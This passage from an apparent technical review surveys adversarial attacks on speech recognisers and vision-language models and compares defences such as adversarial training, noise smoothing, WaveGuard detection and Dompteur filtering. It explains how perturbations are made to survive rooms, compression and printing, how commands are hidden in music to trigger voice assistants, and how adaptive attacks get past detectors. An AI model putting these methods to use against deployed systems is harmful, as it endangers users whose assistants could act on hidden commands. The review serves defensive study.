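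minimise E_{t∼T}[ L(t(x + δ), y*) ] subject to E_{t∼T}[ d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ] ≤ ε

Here E is the average over distortions and d is a distance. As with a universal perturbation, the attacker averages over many examples, but these are distorted versions of one input instead of different inputs. The attacker draws new distortions at each step.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 photographs, which they rotated by up to 22.5 degrees, resized, shifted, brightened or darkened, and overlaid with noise. The classifier gave the attacker's label to an average of 96.4% of the distorted versions of each photograph. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

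A wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method isn't guaranteed to work on distortions outside that range. The method also needs gradients, which JPEG and MP3 compression don't provide in a useful form because they round numbers. Attackers usually solve this with the straight-through estimator, which computes the loss on the compressed file but calculates the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. Individual steps may go in the wrong direction, but on average they improve the perturbation.

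Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation to make their recordings survive random noise at −30 dB, which required a perturbation about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, they used the straight-through estimator and needed a perturbation about 15 dB louder. These increases multiply the perturbation's peak by 3.2 and 5.6, which would raise it from their average of −31 dB to about 9% and 16% of the recording's peak. Carlini and Wagner give no success rates for these tests, so the figures are only a rough guide. MP3 compression may require a particularly large increase because it discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear, which are also the sounds where an attacker would like to hide the perturbation.

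Attacks made without such preparation can lose most of their effect. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested several untargeted attacks on Whisper small with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. The filter lowered the word error rate from 61% to 16% for projected gradient descent and from 99.5% to 7.5% for the muting clip played before the speech. Filtered speech with no attack had an error rate of 6.5%. A version of projected gradient descent that carries momentum between steps still caused an error rate of 39% after filtering.

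### Echoes and simulated rooms

*Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists three obstacles to playing an attack aloud: the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, echoes and background noise. Echoes can be especially damaging because they add delayed copies of the sound. If h is the room's impulse response, the sound a microphone would record after a single click, the signal at sample n is

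x_h(n) = Σₘ x(m) h(n − m)

Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so in audio sampled 16,000 times a second, an echo that travels one metre further than the direct sound arrives about 47 samples later. Many perturbations, such as Zhang and colleagues' attack on HuBERT, depend on exact timing, which echoes can disrupt. But an echo is a weighted sum of earlier samples, so an attacker can easily compute gradients through it and include many simulated rooms in the average.

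Qin and colleagues computed perturbations for the Lingvo recogniser using 1,000 randomly generated rooms and tested them in 100 others. They first found a perturbation that worked in one random room, then raised the limit on the change to each audio sample by 300 and continued until the perturbation worked in several rooms at once. They also made a version that added the masking penalty. In the test rooms, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the ordinary masked attack never produced the target. The table shows how the room-trained versions performed in the test rooms and in the same three listening tasks as before.

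| Version | Exact target in simulated rooms | One clip: "contains noise" | Two clips: chose the original as more natural | Two clips: judged different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rooms | 63% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Trained on rooms, with masking | 50% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

Raising the limit by 400 instead of 300 increased the first success rate only to 65%. Masking worked for 81% of the recordings. The other 19% could no longer produce the target in enough of the training rooms. If the 50% covers only the recordings for which masking worked, the rate for all the recordings would be about 40%.

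Listeners heard noise in the masked recordings far more often once the recordings were designed to survive room echoes. They reported noise in 23% of masked clips and 19% of unaltered ones before this change, and in 83% of masked clips and 6% of unaltered ones after it. The figure for unaltered clips probably fell because the obvious noise in other clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their recordings did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker.

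### Attacks through real loudspeakers

*CommanderSong* (2018) hid voice commands in songs, and *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) hid shorter phrases in four-second clips of music. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) computed perturbations for rooms the attacker had never seen. Protopopov tested a newer recogniser in March 2026. All four groups had the weights of the recognisers they tested.

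| Source | Recogniser | Distance | Target | Best result | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CommanderSong* | Kaldi | 1.5 m | commands of 10 and 12 words | 90% and 96% of words | 1.7 and 1.3 dB |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | two or three words | all 10 plays | 0.2 to 13.4 dB |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | about 3 m | chosen transcripts | 5 of 20 recordings | about 8 dB, averaged over short segments |
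| Protopopov | wav2vec 2.0 | – | chosen transcript | 4 of 10 plays | – |

The results for *CommanderSong* are less impressive than they look because they are based on individual words rather than complete commands. If each word in a ten-word command had an independent 90% chance of being recognized, the whole command would be recognized only 35% of the time. The added noise was also nearly as loud as the music, with a norm of 82% to 86% of the song's. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, but many blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and nobody identified a word of the hidden command.

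Yakura and Sakuma's perfect success rate partly reflects how they selected the recordings. For each combination of music and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, then reported the quietest one that always worked through both a loudspeaker and an FM radio. The same recordings might do worse in another room. Simulating echoes during the search clearly helped, though. Without them, "hello world" required noise louder than the music, with SNRs of about −4 dB instead of 9 and 12 dB.

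They also asked 25 people to listen to each of the six selected clips. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. When the researchers offered eight possible phrases, at most two people per clip chose the right one.

Schönherr and colleagues provide the most realistic test of unfamiliar rooms. They played each recording five times and counted it as a success if Kaldi could transcribe the target without an error. Their best result was 5 of 20 recordings, in a room where sound took 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB. When it took 0.65 seconds, only the version computed with the longest simulated echoes worked, for 2 of 20 recordings. Keeping the noise near the hearing thresholds reduced the best result in the first room to 2 of 20. In another test, one recording worked from outside an office through an open door.

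Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by simulating a wide range of rooms than by adapting the attack to the real room. The word error rates support this, but the two approaches had the same number of complete successes, each with 6 of 60 recordings across speech, music and birdsong.

Protopopov computed attacks over more than 700 simulated rooms, played them through a portable loudspeaker and recorded them on a laptop. Adding a masking penalty unexpectedly raised the number of successful plays from zero to four out of ten. The longer search may explain this better than the masking. It took 11.5 hours instead of one, and each time the penalty increased, it had to find the target again in every simulated room. People still heard the perturbation as noise. With only one recording per setting, the test is weak evidence of how often other phrases would work.

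*Devil's Whisper* targeted commercial speech services and voice assistants, including Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana, without access to their weights. In October 2019, the researchers tried ten short commands, such as "turn off the light", on each of five systems. Perturbations computed on an existing surrogate model worked for 26% of the commands. Adding a second surrogate, trained on the target service's own transcripts, raised this to 98%. This is an important exception, since targeted attacks usually fail to transfer between recognisers, but the attacker had to query the service about 1,500 times.

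The 98% is the share of commands for which at least one recording worked, not the share of plays that worked. About three-quarters of the commands worked in more than 10 of 30 plays. One command worked on an Echo from two metres away, and another worked on Cortana from half a metre. In a listening survey, 66% of responses described noise and 16% described someone talking, but nobody recognised more than half of a command on first hearing. The researchers warn on their website that *Devil's Whisper* recordings become easier to understand once the listener knows the hidden command, so people who read the command first are poor judges of whether it is audible.

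### Photographs, resizing and JPEG

Printers, cameras and JPEG compression are fairly close counterparts to microphone, room and codec effects, and they damage perturbations in similar ways, although Xie and colleagues write that these audio effects have no counterpart for images. The table shows how often photographing a printed picture restored the correct label in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with randomly chosen images.

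| Largest change | Single gradient step | Iterative attack, any wrong label | Iterative attack, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 steps | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 steps | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 steps | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

The single-step attack was the weakest on the original files but survived printing and photography best. It changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, whereas iterative attacks make finer adjustments that printing and photography can erase. The last column is the most relevant to targeted attacks, but even there an attack counted as surviving if the image received any wrong label, not necessarily the one the attacker wanted. Each setting used about 100 images, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

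In separate tests with a budget of 16 steps, changing the brightness or contrast restored fewer than 5% of labels for the first two attacks and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression restored up to 80% or 90% of labels for the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had not designed any of their perturbations to survive these changes.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports tests on six images that were printed and then photographed with an iPhone 13 Pro, using perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Ordinary perturbations did not survive printing. When the attack used the straight-through estimator to account for printing and photography, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These perturbations worked poorly on the original files because they were optimised only for the photographs. Six images are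 too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that small perturbations can survive printing.

Resizing tends to remove fine patterns because it averages neighbouring pixels. Reducing a picture from 1,008 to 336 pixels in each direction combines every nine pixels into one, so changes that alternate in sign largely cancel. An attacker who knows the final size can include the resizing step when computing the perturbation. A full-size screenshot saved without compression may preserve the perturbation, but a scaled or compressed one can weaken it.

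Both printing experiments used image classifiers, so they do not show how well a chosen caption would survive. An exact sentence is probably more fragile than a label because every word has to remain the model's top choice. A rough description may survive more easily. Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o, for example, optimised the picture over random enlarged crops, a form of averaging over distortions. Its success rate was high, so the perturbations also survived any processing OpenAI applied before passing the picture to the model.

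### Which uses are exposed

Systems that automatically describe images, caption videos or moderate content usually process files that users upload. An uploader can control every pixel or audio sample in the original file, and can often test it before publishing. But the platform may resize or compress the file, and may keep its model secret. These obstacles hinder an attacker who needs an exact sentence more than one who only wants to make a transcript unreliable.

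A targeted attack can survive a platform's compression. *CommanderSong* describes a video made for YouTube with the command "open the door" hidden in a song. A phone app from the Chinese company iFlytek transcribed the command when a loudspeaker played the sound up to half a metre away. The example used one short command and a lot of added noise, so it is weak evidence about quieter perturbations or longer sentences.

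Voice assistants, live captions and apps that describe what a phone's camera sees are harder to attack because the attacker cannot control the room, the viewing angle or the distance. Yakura and Sakuma point out that a radio broadcast or public loudspeaker could reach many devices at once. But the recording would have to work in many different rooms, and the attacks that did best in real rooms were often noisy. A successful attack could do more harm on a voice assistant than in a caption, since an assistant may act on the command.

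Updates to a commercial system can also disable an attack. *Devil's Whisper* reports that recordings that triggered Apple's Siri in January 2019 no longer worked by July. An attack in an uploaded file can also fail if the platform processes the file again with a newer model.

There seem to be no publicly documented cases of anyone outside research using an adversarial perturbation to control an image caption or a speech transcript. But such an attack could be hard to identify, because a false caption or transcript may look like an ordinary model error.

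## What defences achieve

Compression or background noise can accidentally destroy a perturbation, but an attacker who expects the distortion can often prepare for it. Attackers can often prepare for deliberate defences too. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and also measures how much the defence worsens performance on ordinary pictures and recordings.

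### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the training inputs and teaches the model to give the correct output anyway:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. The trainer computes new perturbations for every batch because the old ones were computed for weights that have since changed. Each attack step needs its own backward pass, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

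LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP's image encoder, so replacing it with a robust version could protect both. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains this encoder to match perturbed photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with the names of their classes. This distorts the features of things outside those classes. TeCoA's loss also depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so the vector's length can change during training, even though the language model uses both length and direction.

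Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method without labels, called FARE. If φ is the new encoder and φ₀ the original one, the loss is

L_FARE(φ, x) = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

The new encoder is trained to give a perturbed picture the same features that the original encoder gave the clean one, so the rest of LLaVA can stay as it is. Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

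The table shows LLaVA's caption scores on MSCOCO, measured by CIDEr, and how often a targeted attack produced the exact target.

| Encoder | Unaltered | Untargeted, 2/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted success, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 100% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 0% |

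These attacks were adaptive because they used the gradients of the defended model, whose weights contain the whole defence. The targeted attack ran for 10,000 steps on 25 images with each of six targets, including a false stock-market warning and a web address. If the 150 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

FARE was much more reliable at stopping the attacker from choosing the caption than at keeping the caption correct. At 4/255, the untargeted attack still cut the caption score by more than half. The stronger version of FARE also reduced LLaVA's accuracy at reading text in unaltered pictures from 37.1% to 27.6%.

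Attacks computed on the original CLIP worked poorly against models with FARE encoders. Perturbations made for OpenFlamingo cut the score of an ordinary LLaVA to 25.5, but LLaVA with either FARE encoder still scored between 108 and 116.

### Larger budgets and stronger encoders

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues retested FARE in LLaVA with larger images and perturbation budgets. They compared it with the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which were trained from the start on perturbed images from a huge web collection of captioned pictures. These encoders do not have to reproduce CLIP's features, so the researchers trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them. In one version, they also used a three-step attack with a budget of 4/255 to perturb the images during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to follow requests.

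The caption evaluation used 500 MSCOCO images. The basic attack ran for 100 steps and was designed to make one correct caption less likely. The ensemble attack did this for several correct captions, then was repeated at higher numerical precision on the most resistant images.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered | 4/255, basic | 8/255, basic | 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
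| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Trained on perturbed ImageNet only | 77.3 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with perturbed instruction tuning | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L matched the original CLIP almost exactly on unaltered pictures and scored three times as high as FARE under the ensemble attack. FARE's score fell from 48.6 to 17.9 under a stronger attack with the same budget, so testing with only the basic attack would have made FARE look much safer.

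In the targeted tests described earlier, nearly every attack on LLaVA with the original CLIP succeeded. FARE resisted some attacks at 4/255, but most succeeded at 8/255. Both versions of AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks and still captioned the pictures well.

FARE failed more often at 4/255 in Malik and colleagues' tests than in the 2024 tests, where it failed in none of 150. Malik and colleagues used different targets and retrained FARE for pictures of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many values to change. Either difference could explain the higher failure rate.

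Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weakness to the requirement that its features stay close to CLIP's. The comparison with AdvXLCLIP does not isolate that cause, because AdvXLCLIP was also trained on far more data. The encoder trained only on perturbed ImageNet pictures had no such requirement and did worse than FARE, though it is also a smaller network.

The order of training also matters. When the researchers perturbed the images during instruction tuning but kept the original CLIP encoder fixed, the average score over two caption datasets fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on unaltered pictures and reached zero under the ensemble attack. Fixing the encoder probably meant that the language model had to learn from features that no longer described the picture.

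With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same tuning raised the average under the ensemble attack from 41.6 to 43.5. Malik and colleagues call the loss on unaltered pictures minimal and report a fall from 96.1 to 92.1, but their scores for the two datasets average 88.8, not 92.1. Either way, the loss on unaltered pictures is larger than the gain under attack. Most of the protection comes from the encoder, and letting it change during this tuning lowered the average under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

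In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used perturbed images in both training from scratch and instruction tuning. They reported an improvement of about 30% in captioning robustness over earlier methods.

### Speech recognisers trained on attacks

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports on four versions of Whisper small, each trained on perturbed speech by a different method. On unaltered English recordings, their word error rates were 5.7% to 5.9%, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary model. Projected gradient descent raised the ordinary model's error rate to 61%, but it raised the trained models' rates to only 8% to 10%. The muting clip, which almost always silenced the ordinary model, had hardly any effect on the trained models.

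None of these attacks was adaptive, because the researchers computed every perturbation on the ordinary Whisper small and then played it to the trained models. The figures therefore measure protection against transferred attacks, whereas the tests on FARE and AdvXLCLIP measured protection against an attacker with access to the defended model's gradients. Even so, one transferred attack pushed the error rates of all four models above 30%.

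### Adding random noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input before the model receives it. The noise can mask a small perturbation, and a model that tolerates noise will still recognise the speech. The example recording used earlier has a root-mean-square level of 1,000 steps, so a perturbation at an SNR of 35 dB has a level of about 18. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.02 of full scale has a level of 655, about 37 times the perturbation's.

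Olivier and Raj tested this on the multilingual Whisper base model with an untargeted attack. The table gives word error rates.

| Added noise | Unaltered speech | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise prevented more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled those on ordinary speech. The stronger noise was worse in every column. Olivier and Raj used standard projected gradient descent for the attack. They do not describe a version that averages gradients over many draws of the noise, which an attacker who knew about the defence would use.

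Smoothing is unusual in offering a mathematical guarantee. For a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies, let p₁ be the probability of the winning label and p₂ that of the runner-up. No perturbation can change the winner if its L2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.02, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is 0.047. For the example recording at a length of five seconds, that covers only perturbations with an SNR above about 45 dB, which are quieter than either attack in the table. A whole transcript would also have to come out the same in nearly every noisy copy, which is unlikely when the noise is this loud. Olivier and Raj note, too, that the guarantee covers only perturbations with a bounded L2 norm.

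Malik and colleagues added noise to pictures before giving them to an ordinary LLaVA. Caption scores under attack rose from almost zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. The noise moved the features of the attacked pictures back towards those of the originals, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence withstood an attacker who averaged over random noise, but it failed against fully adaptive attackers with complete access. The researchers therefore recommend it only when the attacker does not know how the user processes the picture. They also warned the model in the prompt that the picture might be perturbed, but this barely helped an ordinary LLaVA against the ensemble attack.

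### Detecting and cleaning altered recordings

The chosen transcript of an altered recording is often fragile, and a defender can use this to detect the attack. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording x twice, once as received and once after a transformation g. They raise an alarm if the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold:

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

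Here C is the recogniser and CER is the character error rate, the counterpart of word error rate for single characters.

They tried five transformations. Three are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. Another reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, which keeps the energy in each frequency band but discards the timing of the waves within it, and then estimates a new waveform. The last, linear predictive coding, models the vocal tract as a filter. It predicts each sample from the p samples before it,

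x(n) = Σₖ aₖ x(n − k) + e(n)

and then rebuilds the speech from the coefficients aₖ, with random noise in place of the remainder e(n).

On 100 original and altered recordings for each attack, the transformations detected Carlini and Wagner's attack with 98.5% to 100% accuracy, and Qin and colleagues' masked and room-trained attacks with 95% to 100%. Accuracy fell to between 83% and 92% on universal perturbations, which distort the original transcript instead of replacing it with a very different one. The detector needs no retraining and leaves the recogniser's transcripts unchanged, but it has to transcribe every recording twice and will sometimes flag ordinary speech as an attack.

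An attacker who knows about the detector can ask for the same transcript from both versions:

minimise c ‖δ‖₂² + c₁ L(x + δ, y*) + c₂ L(g(x + δ), y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

Hussain and colleagues ran this adaptive attack and found the simple transformations easier to get around than the mel spectrogram and linear predictive coding. To defeat those two, the perturbation has to remain in the features that carry the speech, which an attacker could not easily achieve without adding clearly audible noise. These defences make attacks harder, but the evidence for their strength comes from an attack designed by the team that built them.

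A similar detector from Yang and colleagues failed when other researchers tested it. It transcribed the opening of a recording on its own and compared the result with the opening of the full transcript. The two should agree for ordinary speech, but a perturbation computed for the whole recording may not work on a fragment. According to Hussain and colleagues, later attackers added the loss on fragments of several lengths to their objective and fooled the detector every time, with very little extra distortion.

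Many defences have failed because their designers tested them against attacks that ignored the defence, and attackers then took it into account when computing the perturbation. The straight-through estimator and averaging over distortions, which help a perturbation survive compression and echoes, also work against many cleaning steps. A recording has tens of thousands of samples to adjust, so one more condition on the transcript is often easy to meet. Hussain and colleagues cite guidelines under which defenders should assume an "infinitely thorough" opponent.

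AudioPure (2023) cleans recordings instead of checking them. It adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into clean speech step by step. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, it reduced Whisper small's error rate under projected gradient descent from 61% to 8%, but raised the rate on unaltered English speech from 4.8% to 6.2%. The paper reports a much larger increase for unaltered Chinese speech, from a character error rate of 6.3% to 27.7%. The 27.7% may be a mistake, since recordings that began with the muting clip had an error rate of only 6.0% after the same cleaning.

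Zhang and colleagues tried to clean recordings altered by their own ensemble attack, which had raised the word error rate of VibeVoice-ASR, a Microsoft recogniser, to 104% on English speech from many speakers. AudioPure lowered this to 22%, two ordinary noise removers to 38% and 43%, and three of WaveGuard's transformations to between 56% and 73%. WaveGuard's designers intended these transformations mainly to detect attacks, so WaveGuard might still have detected this one even though it recovered the transcript poorly. Zhang and colleagues call these defences adaptive, but they did not design the attack to overcome them.

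### Removing what people cannot hear

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that attacks will exist and try to make them audible. They remove the parts of a recording that people cannot hear and train the recogniser on what remains, so that an attacker has to put the perturbation where people can hear it.

If S(n, k) is the strength of the sound in window n and frequency band k, and H(n, k) is the hearing threshold there, the filter keeps

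T(n, k) = S(n, k) if S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ, and 0 otherwise

Here Φ is a setting in decibels, not the normal distribution. At Φ = 0 the filter removes only what lies below the threshold, and at higher values it also removes faint sounds that people can hear. A second filter discards everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

The recogniser was Kaldi, trained on about 81 hours of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. Its word error rate on ordinary speech was 5.9% without the defence, 6.1% at Φ = 0 and 7.8% at Φ = 14. Unmodified Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.7% on filtered recordings, so it had been relying partly on sounds that people do not hear.

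The adaptive attacker knew everything about the system, could add as much noise as necessary, and calculated gradients only for the parts of the sound that passed the filters. The target for all 50 recordings was "send secret financial report". For each recording, the researchers kept the quietest successful attack from four searches of up to 2,000 steps. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is averaged over 16-millisecond segments, and a negative value means the noise has more energy than the speech.

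| System and attack | Exact target | Average SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise that the attacker had to add 24.33 dB more noise, which is the difference between the masked attack on Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 12, which succeeded on only two recordings. At Φ = 0 every attack succeeded, with noise about 5 dB louder than in the masked attack. Removing only inaudible sound therefore does little to stop an attacker, although the attacker can no longer keep the noise below the hearing threshold. The strong protection came from also removing sounds that people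 can hear, which raised the error rate on ordinary speech.

In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily distinguish attacks on Dompteur from both ordinary recordings and attacks on unmodified Kaldi. When commands were hidden in music instead of speech, 45 of 50 attacks still worked at Φ = 6, but only 3 worked at Φ = 12.

### A speech tokenizer trained to resist noise

Many recent speech models begin with a tokenizer, a network that condenses sound into features (vectors or discrete codes) for a language model. Zhang and colleagues' ensemble attack disrupts these features, so in the same paper they trained a tokenizer, ROSETok, to keep them stable.

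ROSETok was first trained on about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. From each noisy recording, it had to reconstruct the clean one and produce features that matched those Whisper's encoder gave for the clean version. The researchers called the resulting model ROSETok-Base. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered by the researchers' own attack to produce ROSETok-AAF.

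The tokenizer comparison used a small language model trained on clean speech to recognise the intent of spoken commands, then tested on altered recordings. The scores below are out of 100.

| Tokenizer | Unaltered | Random noise | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before rounding to codes | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok-Base | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
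| ROSETok-AAF | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken, which was designed to withstand noise, handled random noise very well but lost most of its score under attack. ROSETok-Base kept about two-thirds of its score without any training on the attack. ROSETok-AAF scored higher, but its result is weaker evidence of general robustness because it was trained on the same attack used to test it.

Taking the features from Whisper was important. When HuBERT replaced Whisper, ROSETok-Base reconstructed speech equally well, but its score on a simpler test of the same commands fell from 73.9 to 31.5.

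The attack in this comparison was not adaptive, because it took its gradients from the same surrogates as before rather than from ROSETok. An attacker with ROSETok's weights could target its features directly. Recognising a command's intent is also easier than transcribing every word, so the scores do not show how accurate a transcript would be.

### Resynthesising the voice

Most defences for speech assume that the attacker adds a small amount of noise to the waveform. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which rebuilds the recording from altered speech features, works differently:

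x_adv = V(E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.1 ‖E(x)‖₂

E is the WavLM encoder, and V is the HiFi-GAN vocoder. The attack adjusts δ for 50 steps to lower the probability of the correct transcript under Whisper small, and it takes about ten seconds per recording. The budget applies to the features, so the new waveform can differ from the original by much more than the perturbations used in adversarial training.

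The table compares its word error rates with those of VMI-FGSM, the noise attack that did best against these defences. Both attacks used gradients from the undefended Whisper small model.

| Defence of Whisper small | Unaltered speech | VMI-FGSM | Resynthesised voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Training on attacks, four models | 5.7–5.9% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
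| WaveGuard's transformation | 6.8% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 42.4% | 70.9% |

AudioPure and training on attacks lost most of their benefit against the resynthesised voice, but WaveGuard's transformation worked about equally well against both attacks. The error rate was only 6.6% without the part of the loss that attacks the transcript, so resynthesis alone does not explain the errors. The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a phone's microphone, with an error rate of 78.2% on 100 recordings, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played the same way.

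Ten volunteers transcribed the altered recordings with a word error rate of 5.47%, so the words were still easy to understand. They judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals when they heard both, and found no obvious distortion in 92% of those they heard alone.

The attack only makes transcripts wrong, so it does not show that an attacker could get a chosen sentence past these defences. It was also not designed to counter them, and an adaptive version might do even more damage. Defenders could add resynthesised speech to adversarial training, but the paper leaves such defences to future work.
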